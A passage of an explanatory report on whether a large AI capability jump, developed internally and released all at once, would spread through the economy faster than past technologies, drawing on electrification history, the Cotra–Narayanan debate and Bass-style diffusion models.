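# Would a Large AI Capability Jump, Released All at Once, Spread Faster Than Past Technologies?

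## What is being asked, and how delays are measured

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users, including the changes in work that make it useful. Economists have measured it since the 1950s and have found that most new technologies take years or decades to change how people work. Most improvements in artificial intelligence (AI) have so far reached the public through successive versions, each somewhat better than the last. A developer could instead build up a large improvement inside its own laboratory and release it all at once. This report asks whether people and organisations would still need years or decades to absorb such a system, or whether it would spread faster because it was so far ahead of its predecessors.

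A capability jump is a large gain in what AI systems can do, relative to the best system the public had before. A one-step release makes the whole jump available at once, whereas a staged release makes each improvement available as it is made. Invention is the first working demonstration of something new, and product development turns it into something people can buy and use. Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or country to start using it. Diffusion is the spread that results from many such decisions over time.

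Counting adopters measures only part of a technology's spread. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) separates the share of potential users who have a technology from how intensively each of them uses it. Two countries may both have telephones, for example, while one has a telephone on every desk and the other has one in each post office. AI forecasters need a similar distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from operational deployment, and both from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. The later date requires deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap is imprecise, since a change of wording can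 move such answers by 10 to 15 years, but that effect is far too small to explain the whole gap.

### Three delays

Suppose an AI laboratory has a model that can listen to a doctor's appointment and write a good note for the patient's record.

The product delay is the time from that working capability to a product that ordinary users can operate. Somebody has to build the app, connect it to clinics' record-keeping software, and test how it performs when a child is screaming in the room.

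The uptake delay runs from the day the product becomes available until most of those who could benefit have used it at least once. Clinics have to hear about it, find the money, ask a lawyer about recording patients, and perhaps wait to see how well it works for a nearby practice.

The reorganisation delay is the time between first use and the changes to workflows, roles and rules that produce most of the benefit. At first, the doctor finishes the paperwork half an hour earlier and nothing else at the clinic changes. The larger gain comes when the clinic rearranges its appointments, finds other work for the typist and decides who is responsible for errors in AI-written notes.

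These delays overlap across a population. One clinic may have reorganized its work around the tool before another has heard of it, so adding up the three average delays would overstate the total. A better model also may not shorten all three equally. If it makes fewer errors, it needs less engineering around it, which shortens the product delay, but a clinic's lawyer may take just as long to review it.

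### How a jump could build up unseen

AI developers use their own models before they release them, a practice known as internal deployment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with staff from leading AI companies, academics and officials. According to the report, the companies already use their best models to build better ones, and researchers often start using a new model before the public can.

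A head start may not matter much by itself, but it matters more if the internal models speed up research, because the developer then makes more progress in each month of secrecy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that using AI increased their output fourfold, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude remains much weaker at choosing which problems to work on, and Anthropic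 does not yet have a system that can design its own successor.

These figures also show fast diffusion, with AI going from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it in fifteen months. Few workplaces could match the conditions. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers at AI companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses well, and that AI developers understand AI research better than they understand any other line of work. Even so, Anthropic found that human review became the new bottleneck once Claude produced more code.

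The last condition for a large jump to be released all at once is that a company first decides to withhold it. Toner and colleagues argue that if automated research gives a company its competitive edge, the company may keep its best model to itself for longer. They suggest that companies disclose the gap between their internal and public models. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely behind closed doors, and considers it quite possible that most of the public will fail to notice even a dramatic acceleration in its early stages. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough inside a laboratory suddenly produces vastly more advanced systems. Forethought doubts that this is the most likely path,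 because technological progress rarely has large discontinuities and today's systems already seem close to changing a good deal. The question of how fast a jump would spread also applies to much smaller jumps.

Such a jump might also be larger in some fields than in others. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected developers to need fresh data and much trial and error in each new field. If the second group is right, part of the product delay would remain at release, however long the developer had worked on the model in the laboratory.

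### The historical baseline

The usual example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 as a parallel to the computer. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations for lighting in 1881. Yet electricity supplied only about 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and 11% in 1904 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). The share passed 50% around 1920. By 1929 it was about 78% (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

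Devine explains what had to change on the factory floor. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. When manufacturers first bought electric motors, from about 1883, they generally used them to turn the same shafts and changed nothing else. They then moved to group drive, in which a motor and a short shaft served a cluster of machines, and finally to unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor.

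Unit drive let owners spread factories over a single storey, arrange machines to suit the flow of materials, and alter one department without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect this with a rise in productivity growth. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In their account, owners had waited largely because replacing old plants that still worked was not profitable. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Electricity does not explain all of the growth in the 1920s, since wages had risen sharply when mass immigration ended, and employers were reorganising labour at the same time.

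The product delay was short, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower were on the market by 1885. Uptake took until about 1920, if it is measured by when motors supplied half of all drive capacity. Reorganisation lasted well into the 1920s.

That last part is disputed. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with others, both in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Near the plants, the industries that used a lot of power were already gaining in productivity relative to the others by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had also become more capital-intensive and changed their mix of workers. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. Most of their data come from censuses ten years apart, so "within ten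 years" could mean two years or nine. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* looked at individual factories and found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, much of the famous delay in electrifying factories was a wait for power cheap enough to be worth buying, and factories reorganised fairly quickly once they had it. This matters for an AI capability jump because a much better product could shorten that kind of wait, but would do less for an owner held back by an old building that is still usable.

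In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft has an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Just over half of the variation came from differences between technologies. Countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers.

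People who expect AI to behave as a "normal technology" can point to such averages, which are easy to misread. The lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. It therefore includes the product delay and the start of uptake, but not the reorganisation of work. The average also covers both poor and rich countries. In an update with 31 technologies and 139 countries, Fink and colleagues found a mean lag of 41 years, and that developing economies, after adopting technologies, used them about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

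### When the clock starts

All these lags depend on a starting date that somebody has to choose. In its simplest form, the curve that Fink and colleagues describe for each technology and country is

y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the output produced with the technology, t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The b terms set the curve's height, its long-run trend and the strength of its bend. Since τ and D enter only as a sum, the data can reveal only τ + D, the year in which the technology arrived. Move the date of invention ten years later and the lag shrinks by ten years, though nothing in the world has changed.

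The choice of starting date noticeably affects their results. They date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and get average lags of 56 and 37 years. They date the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks from public or commercial launch, after the engineering was done, and get lags of eight, seven and two years. Their estimate that lags have been falling much faster for inventions made since 1990 rests only on those three networks. Some of the contrast is surely real, since solar panels stayed expensive for decades and a new mobile network can build on the old one, but some of it comes from measuring solar power and electric cars from early versions and mobile networks from launch.

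Secrecy can produce the same illusion, which is a problem with wartime technologies that the public first saw in finished form. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI capability first works, crudely, in year 0 and reaches its final quality in year 6. The developer could either release versions from year 1 onwards or release nothing until year 6.

| | Staged release | One-step release |
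|---|---|---|
| First working version in the laboratory | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| First public version | Year 1 | Year 6 |
| Final capability released | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Wide and deep use of the final capability | Year 10 | Year 11 |
| Delay counted from invention | 10 years | 11 years |
| Delay counted from first public release | 9 years | 5 years |
| Delay counted from release of the final capability | 4 years | 5 years |

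Measured from first public release, the one-step history looks almost twice as fast, taking five years instead of nine. But its users reach the same point a year later than users in the other history. The measurement leaves out five years of development and refinement because nobody outside could see them.

The arithmetic does not settle which history is really faster. If year 11 were year 9 instead, the one-step release would be faster on every clock. That could happen if early versions led organisations to spend money on tools and habits they later had to abandon, or if poor first impressions put people off. The gradual release could be faster if users of the early versions learned things they would need for the final one, or built the connections to their own records and procedures in advance.

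The relevant comparison is therefore between a staged and a one-step release of the same final capability, judged by when that capability is in wide and deep use. Use is "wide" when most of those who could benefit are using the capability, and "deep" when they have changed their work enough to get most of the benefit. For the note-taking system, that is the year in which most clinics run their day around it, whether they first saw a clumsy early version or the final one. This comparison assumes that the final capability and its completion date are the same under both kinds of release. That is a simplification, since public feedback may improve a model, and a developer that withholds a model may use it for research. Without this assumption, though, faster development in the laboratory could be mistaken for faster spread among users.

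## Arguments about whether more capable AI would spread faster

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that Asterisk magazine published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about whether fast progress inside AI companies would bring fast change outside them. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton.

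Cotra fears that most of AI's effects will come late. Companies might use their best systems almost entirely for AI and chip research, and sell only enough products to stay in business. A good personal assistant is hard to build now but would be much easier after a few years of explosive progress, so a company has a reason to wait. When it turned to the outside world, it would have a flexible system that products like ChatGPT had not prepared anyone for.

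For this to happen, companies have to follow that strategy, the research has to pay off within a few years, and the resulting system has to do unfamiliar jobs without long practice at each one. Narayanan partly accepts the first condition because some executives have described the strategy openly, but he thinks companies have had to put more effort into products than they wanted to. He rejects the third condition. He says AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn inside real organisations while doing real tasks. He therefore predicts that the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual, no matter what happens inside AI companies.

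Narayanan named several things that would change his mind. The most convincing would be a real-world skill developed mostly in the lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough to do people's shopping would count even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. A general assistant that worked out of the box by 2026 would be "a big shift". So would evidence from inside AI companies that AI systems were working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Cotra proposed testing how well training on games, simulations and a company's internal work transfers to messier tasks, but she named no result that would make her drop her worry.

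Something like the last item on Narayanan's list has begun to happen. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Leading research tasks is still some way from controlling budgets, so this does not contradict what Narayanan said in 2025. He replied in September that the company's figures did not imply an approaching explosion. He also predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity, because people would keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. This is good evidence about models that still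 need people for the work between tasks, but weaker evidence about a jump large enough to cover that work too, which is the case Cotra has in mind.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the general case for slow spread in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" is a broad category for them and includes electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their reasoning comes to this:

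1. A new AI method has little economic effect until people have built products with it, trained workers, reorganised their firms and settled the laws and norms for its use.
2. These steps happen at the speed of people and institutions.
3. A more capable model does not speed them up much.
4. So even a very capable model would take decades to transform the economy.

*AGI is not a milestone*, a newsletter follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, applies that paper's argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It argues that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no immediate consequences for businesses or policymakers. It also argues that workers would move to tasks that hadn't been automated yet, so there would be no single moment when AI took over the work.

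The historical record supports the first two premises fairly well, but the third is harder to defend. The two authors accept that language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build, so capability has shortened the product delay in at least one field. The wait for cheap power in factory electrification also suggests that some delays that look institutional would shrink if adopters were offered something better. The premise is more convincing for laws and professional rules, which do not change because a product has improved.

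Much of their evidence on AI itself comes from about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most of these tools still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to check for safety. This shows that cautious institutions can ignore a better method for a long time. But the better methods would have made the scores only somewhat more accurate, and the same hospitals and courts might adopt a method that offered a very large gain.

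Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems might one day improve themselves in a runaway loop, and that this might cause some sudden effects, but they would still expect widespread diffusion to be slower. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

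### Whose adoption counts

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to advance very quickly. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had to hold meetings, pay a vendor and hire people to connect the software to its systems. A doctor can ask a general chatbot a question, and many do so without the hospital's permission. Because a chatbot is general and somewhat humanlike, people can fit it into their existing work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

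The group also argues in its reply that three sectors matter most: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. In a survey the group cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department has signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, although these show that it intends to use AI and are only weak evidence of how much it does. The group concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms would need to build robots and refit factories.

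This reply is weaker than it may seem, because "some actors use it soon" and "most of the economy uses it soon" are separate claims. Cotra makes the same distinction with terms from logic. A universal claim, such as AI replacing people in every job, comes true only when even the most conservative adopters in medicine and law use AI. An existential claim, that AI will have explosive consequences somewhere, comes true if they start in just one place. She worries about the second kind, particularly harmful uses, which regulation and cautious customers would not slow down.

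Narayanan and the AI Futures Project could therefore both be right. Early use by a few would lead to wide and deep use by most only if fast adopters pushed out the slow ones or forced them to follow. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the normal-technology essay, describes how nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or firms that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws could outcompete everyone else. That is plausible for translation or bookkeeping, where customers can change supplier quickly. A hospital is much harder to displace, because a rival needs a building, licences and staff before it can treat anyone. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but it does not explain how they would persuade a regulator to give up its own procedures.

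Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people in AI safety often hold together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Only the third claim is about diffusion, and proving the first two would not establish it.

### The worker analogy

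Some people think current models are not good enough, and that talk of slow diffusion covers this up. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and argues that AGI could do whatever they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes and adds that an AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is risky because good and bad candidates are hard to tell apart, but a company could copy an AI worker it had already vetted. Companies hire people all the time despite this risk, so Patel reasons that they would spend trillions of dollars a year on models as capable as people. They spend far less, so he concludes that the models must lack something, which he thinks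 is mainly the ability to learn on the job.

The conclusion follows if companies would absorb a humanlike AI as easily as they absorb people, but there are reasons to doubt that they would. Even skilled immigrants do not always start immediately, and a foreign doctor usually needs a local licence before treating patients. Contracts, insurance and courts are already set up to deal with human employees and to settle who is liable for their mistakes. A firm that hires one more accountant can also carry on as before, but a firm that gains the equivalent of a thousand has to decide what they should all do and who checks their work. The analogy with skilled immigrants is a good reason to expect a short product delay and perhaps a short uptake delay. It has little bearing on reorganisation, because a newcomer who fits into an existing job does not change the job.

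In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel told Anthropic's chief executive that diffusion was "cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do something. Amodei agreed that current models fall short of AGI but said that diffusion delays are also real. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which any developer can easily install. Individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies, which have to put them through legal and security reviews and explain the expense to several layers of management. Both kinds of customer can buy the same model, so a lack of capability cannot explain why large companies are slower.

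However, the difference Amodei describes is a matter of months. He says large companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and some find it so productive that they take shortcuts in their purchasing rules. They moved more slowly when Anthropic offered them only the plain programming interface. If he is right, a more useful product shortens the uptake delay, though he is describing his own customers and has a product to sell. He also cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Those figures don't separate the effects of new customers, heavier use by existing customers and better models.

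Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", a system with the intellectual ability of many Nobel Prize winners, to spread faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast". He thinks it might generate trillions of dollars in revenue within one or two years of its arrival, and that it could take five, though he is sceptical that it would take so long. His company, Anthropic, spends in a way that is consistent with this uncertainty. It has to order computing capacity a year or two in advance, and it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion. Because Amodei sells AI, he has a strong incentive to predict rapid adoption, so his unwillingness to bet the company on it is some evidence that adoption could be slower. Revenue also overstates how far a technology has spread, because customers start to pay well before they have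 reorganised their work.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by 13 November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still attributes the limited usefulness of current models to their inability to learn. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but it cannot be his video editor. More capable AI would therefore not necessarily spread faster, because an enormous jump in mathematics can do almost nothing to shorten the delays in another line of work.

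### When later models overtake earlier ones

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described another way AI's effects could arrive together. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit an imperfect model into their systems, and models keep improving while they do it. Eventually a model arrives that can operate a computer like a remote employee and needs much less fitting. It may start doing valuable work before companies have finished integrating its predecessors, which would make AI's economic effect jump. This could happen even if developers withheld no models. Under a staged release, a company that skipped the intermediate models would also experience the last one as a sudden arrival.

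Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might take off, makes a related point as a conditional: if the delay before use is shorter for more advanced AI, then impact rises faster than capability. Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose that a developer releases a model at date T₁ and a more capable one at T₂, and that users take D₁ and D₂ years to put them to wide and deep use. The time between the two effects is

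(T₂ + D₂) − (T₁ + D₁) = (T₂ − T₁) − (D₁ − D₂)

If two models take equally long to spread, their economic effects arrive as far apart as their releases. Suppose one model is released in 2027 and takes ten years to spread, and a better one is released in 2030 and takes eight. Their effects arrive in 2037 and 2038, only one year apart, although the gain took three years to develop. If the better model takes only four years to spread, it is in wide use by 2034, three years before the first would have been. Aschenbrenner describes this last case, in which users may never finish adopting the first model.

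The conditional is sound, but it doesn't show that D₂ is smaller than D₁. A model that behaves like an employee should need less engineering around it, but it may need more supervision because it does more. Narayanan points out that AI research assistants, which produce a report for somebody to read, have worked better than AI shopping agents, which spend money. A company might let a weak model draft emails after a short review but take far longer to let a strong one send payments. In that case, the delay would grow with capability.

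A sudden effect can also come late. In the first example, the economy changes abruptly, but eight years after the better model came out. In a one-step release, the intermediate model never reaches the public, so only D₂ matters, and D₂ might be longer for people who have had no practice with anything similar.

### Would the system work outside the laboratory?

All the arguments for fast spread after a one-step release depend on the assumption, not always stated, that a system developed without wide public use would work in ordinary workplaces when it came out. If it did not, the developer would have to spend the first months or years after release fixing problems that a staged release would have exposed earlier.

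The slow development of self-driving cars is the main reason to doubt the assumption. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts them with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Second Thoughts notes that AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because each improvement had to go through road trials before developers could safely attempt the next. The trials turned up problems that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as a group of Waymo's driverless cars crowding into a parking lot and honking at one another in the middle of the night.

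Software has also done well in testing and then failed in use. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of medical records systems, seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It was an older, narrow tool, and a system that could notice its own mistakes might have done better.

Patel's objection also applies to newer models. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that training a model separately for every small task like this makes no sense. People are useful because they learn such tasks from a few words of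 feedback.

The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades reflect AI's need for data rather than the difficulty of driving. If future systems learn as efficiently as people do, most of the delay goes away. Cotra suggests that practice on other tasks might make this possible. In her illustrative example, a model that had practiced ten million rounds of video games might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She also suspects that current agents are unreliable because one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors, remain below human level, and that fixing these could improve many kinds of work at once. Narayanan thinks slow, laborious progress is more likely but agreed that it is not logically necessary.

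Programming offers some evidence for Cotra's side. Amodei says customers seldom complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code, because the model can read the code and learn in minutes what might take a new employee months. Patel answers that programmers write down most of what matters, and that few other jobs leave such a complete record.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, two researchers disagree about when this will change. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives only about a 20% chance that such an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Neither forecast is evidence that lab-built systems can already handle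 messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and that the best attempts to measure the problem are odd experiments such as having AI manage a real café and a real shop. It lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

A system that could learn on the job could be released before it had experience of every workplace. Some of the product delay would then come after release. The delay might also shrink, since copies of a model can share what they learn. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their clients and the next thousand to learn less. Sharing helps with problems that many clients have in common, but an AI system would still have to learn the unwritten habits of a particular clinic by working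 there, as a new receptionist does.

Patel also doubts that this ability would arrive all at once. In December 2025 he predicted that some company would make partial progress on it and release the result, and that rivals would then copy and improve it. If he is right, the ability most likely to make a one-step release spread quickly would instead reach the public in a series of partial versions.

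The assumption is most plausible where the developer's work resembles the customer's. Like other organisations, an AI company has deadlines, old software and disagreements between colleagues, so a model used there for a year has had real practice at programming and research, but none at admitting patients or running a production line.

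## What diffusion models say about a large jump in quality

The case for a sudden economic effect depends on users adopting a better AI model faster than they adopted its predecessor. Economists and marketing researchers have studied this question for products from seed corn to game consoles, and have written equations for how adoption grows. The best-known equations have no term for product quality. Applying them to a capability jump requires deciding which parameters the jump would change, and the evidence for that is patchy.

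### The Bass curve

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the standard equation in 1969. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share who have not adopted yet, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt. The constant p stands for outside influence, such as advertising or a buyer's own interest. The term qF stands for imitation, which grows stronger as more people adopt.

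To find F at any date, put everything that contains F on one side and split the fraction in two:

dt = dF / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = [1/(p + q)] × [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF

Integrating from F = 0 at t = 0 gives

(p + q)t = ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))]

which rearranges to the form that Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, print as the solution:

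F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)]

When q is larger than p, this is an S-shaped curve. Setting F to one half gives the time until half the market has adopted:

T = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, half the market adopts after about 6.5 years. The table shows what happens if a better product doubles q or triples p.

| Approximate years until | 10% adopt | 50% adopt | 90% adopt |
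|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| q doubles to 0.76 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| p triples to 0.09 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |

Tripling p and doubling q have similar effects on the halfway date but different effects on the rest of the curve. A sensational launch might triple p, and the first tenth of the market would then adopt within a year. The last adopters would still be slow, because they mostly wait to see what others do. A product whose benefits are obvious to colleagues and competitors might double q instead. That helps less at the start, when there is hardly anyone to imitate, but the market reaches 90% adoption over a year sooner than it would with p tripled. Rapid sales in the first months after a release are therefore a poor guide to when most of the market will have adopted.

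A better product can also attract people who would never have bought the old one, which increases the size of the market, usually written m. The curve doesn't show m because F is only a share of the market. If m doubles while p and q stay the same, the number of users is twice as large at every date and grows twice as fast, but reaching half the market still takes 6.5 years.

In either case the curve counts first adoptions, so it covers the uptake delay but not the reorganisation delay.

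### Two generations

Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, extended the curve to products that replace one another. For two generations, the numbers of units in use are

S₁ = m₁F₁(t)[1 − F₂(t − τ)]

S₂ = F₂(t − τ)[m₂ + m₁F₁(t)]

Here τ is the second generation's release date, and F₂ is zero until then. The first generation has m₁ potential users, and F₁ is the share of them it has reached. The second generation appeals to all of these and to m₂ more, who had no use for the first. After τ, a share F₂ of the first generation's users moves to the second, which shifts m₁F₁F₂ from S₁ to S₂. Eventually S₁ falls to zero and S₂ rises to m₁ + m₂.

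Norton and Bass applied the model to shipments of memory chips. They estimated its parameters from part of the data and projected shipments for later periods. Chips are a favourable case because a chip with more memory does the same job as its predecessor, and the manufacturers who buy it already know how to design products around such chips. Switching to the new chip therefore required little of the reorganisation that took so long in electrified factories.

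Suppose the seller releases only the second generation, still at date τ. It makes more sense to treat everyone as a potential customer for it, so that S₂ = (m₁ + m₂)F₂(t − τ), than to set F₁ to zero in the equations. That would leave S₂ = m₂F₂, which assumes that the first generation's customers wouldn't want something better. The next table compares the two policies for 100 firms, with m₁ = 60, m₂ = 40, five years between the releases, and the earlier values of p and q for both generations.

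| Number of firms | Seller releases both | Seller releases only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Using the second generation 5 years after its release | 29 | 33 |
| Using either generation at that date | 62 | 33 |
| Using the second generation 10 years after its release | 80 | 81 |
| Using either generation at that date | 91 | 81 |

Releasing both generations puts far more firms on some version of the technology in the meantime. With the one-step release, half the firms are using the final version about a quarter of a year sooner. This small lead, equal to m₁F₂(1 − F₁), is not evidence for one-step releases. It arises because the two-generation equations let a firm in the first group adopt the second generation only after the first adoption curve has reached that firm, whereas real firms can skip a version.

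The larger difficulty is that Norton and Bass kept p and q the same for every generation. F₂ therefore has the same shape whether the second generation is slightly better than the first or a hundred times better, and extra quality can only add to m₂. With p and q held constant, the model cannot be used to test whether a large jump would spread faster, because its equations already rule that out. Shi and Chumnumpan let p and q differ between generations, which removes the restriction but does not explain what would make the values higher or lower.

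### Whether later generations spread faster

Attempts to measure p and q for successive generations have reached different answers. Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010), in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects*, say the main limitation of the Norton–Bass model is that it keeps p and q constant across generations. They cite Islam and Meade, who tested this assumption on data for mobile phones in several European countries and for IBM mainframe computers, and rejected it in most cases. Those rejections show that the generations differed, but not whether the later one spread faster or slower.

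A wider comparison covers 39 generations of products in 12 markets, including televisions, video game consoles, disk drives and steelmaking. The average time from launch to takeoff, when slow early sales turn into rapid growth, fell from 7.3 years for first generations to 5.6 for second and 2.9 for third. The video cassette recorder, for example, took five years to take off, and the DVD player took one. The rest of the curve hardly changed. Assuming p and q grow by the same fraction from each generation to the next, the best estimate of that fraction was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every market except steelmaking.

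Even the shorter time to takeoff may have little to do with generations. Later generations also come out in later years, when buyers are richer and news travels faster. In a regression that included both launch year and generation number, later launch years were associated with quicker takeoff, but generation had no statistically significant effect. In *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, Van den Bulte (2000) similarly found that purchasing power, demographics and the nature of the products accounted for nearly all of the long-term change in how fast households adopt new products.

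These results count against the idea that each new version of a product automatically spreads faster than the last, but they are much weaker evidence about a large jump. Launch year and generation number rise together, and 12 markets is a small sample for separating their effects. The estimated effect of one further generation was about as large as that of launching four years later, but it was too imprecise to rely on. The regression also had no measure of how much better each generation was, so a modest improvement in personal computers counted the same as the change from one kind of television to another. Finally, the equations used to estimate δ let customers upgrade only to the next generation, whereas a large jump released all at once makes every customer skip several.

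Research on the time between technology generations comes closer to the case of a withheld model. Pae and Lehmann studied 45 technologies in 15 industries, with gaps ranging from two years for memory chips to more than 30 for steelmaking. Michalakelis and colleagues summarise the result as showing that after a longer gap, the next generation starts more slowly but then grows faster. In the Bass model, this means a lower p and a higher q. The two changes can nearly cancel out. With half the original p and one and a half times the original q, half the market adopts after 6.3 years instead of 6.5. Van den Bulte has disputed the finding, and most of the gaps in these data were not periods when a seller kept a finished product secret. Still, the finding gives some reason to expect a slow start after a long gap between releases, even if adoption later speeds up.

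### Profit and the size of the investment

How fast a new product spreads might depend on how much buyers gain from it, whatever its place in a series. The classic evidence comes from Griliches (1957), who asked in *Hybrid Corn* why some parts of the United States had taken up hybrid seed much earlier and faster than others. For each area, he fitted a logistic curve, which is a Bass curve driven by imitation alone, to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids. He compared the curves by their starting dates, slopes and ceilings. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, puts the sample at 132 crop reporting districts in 31 states.

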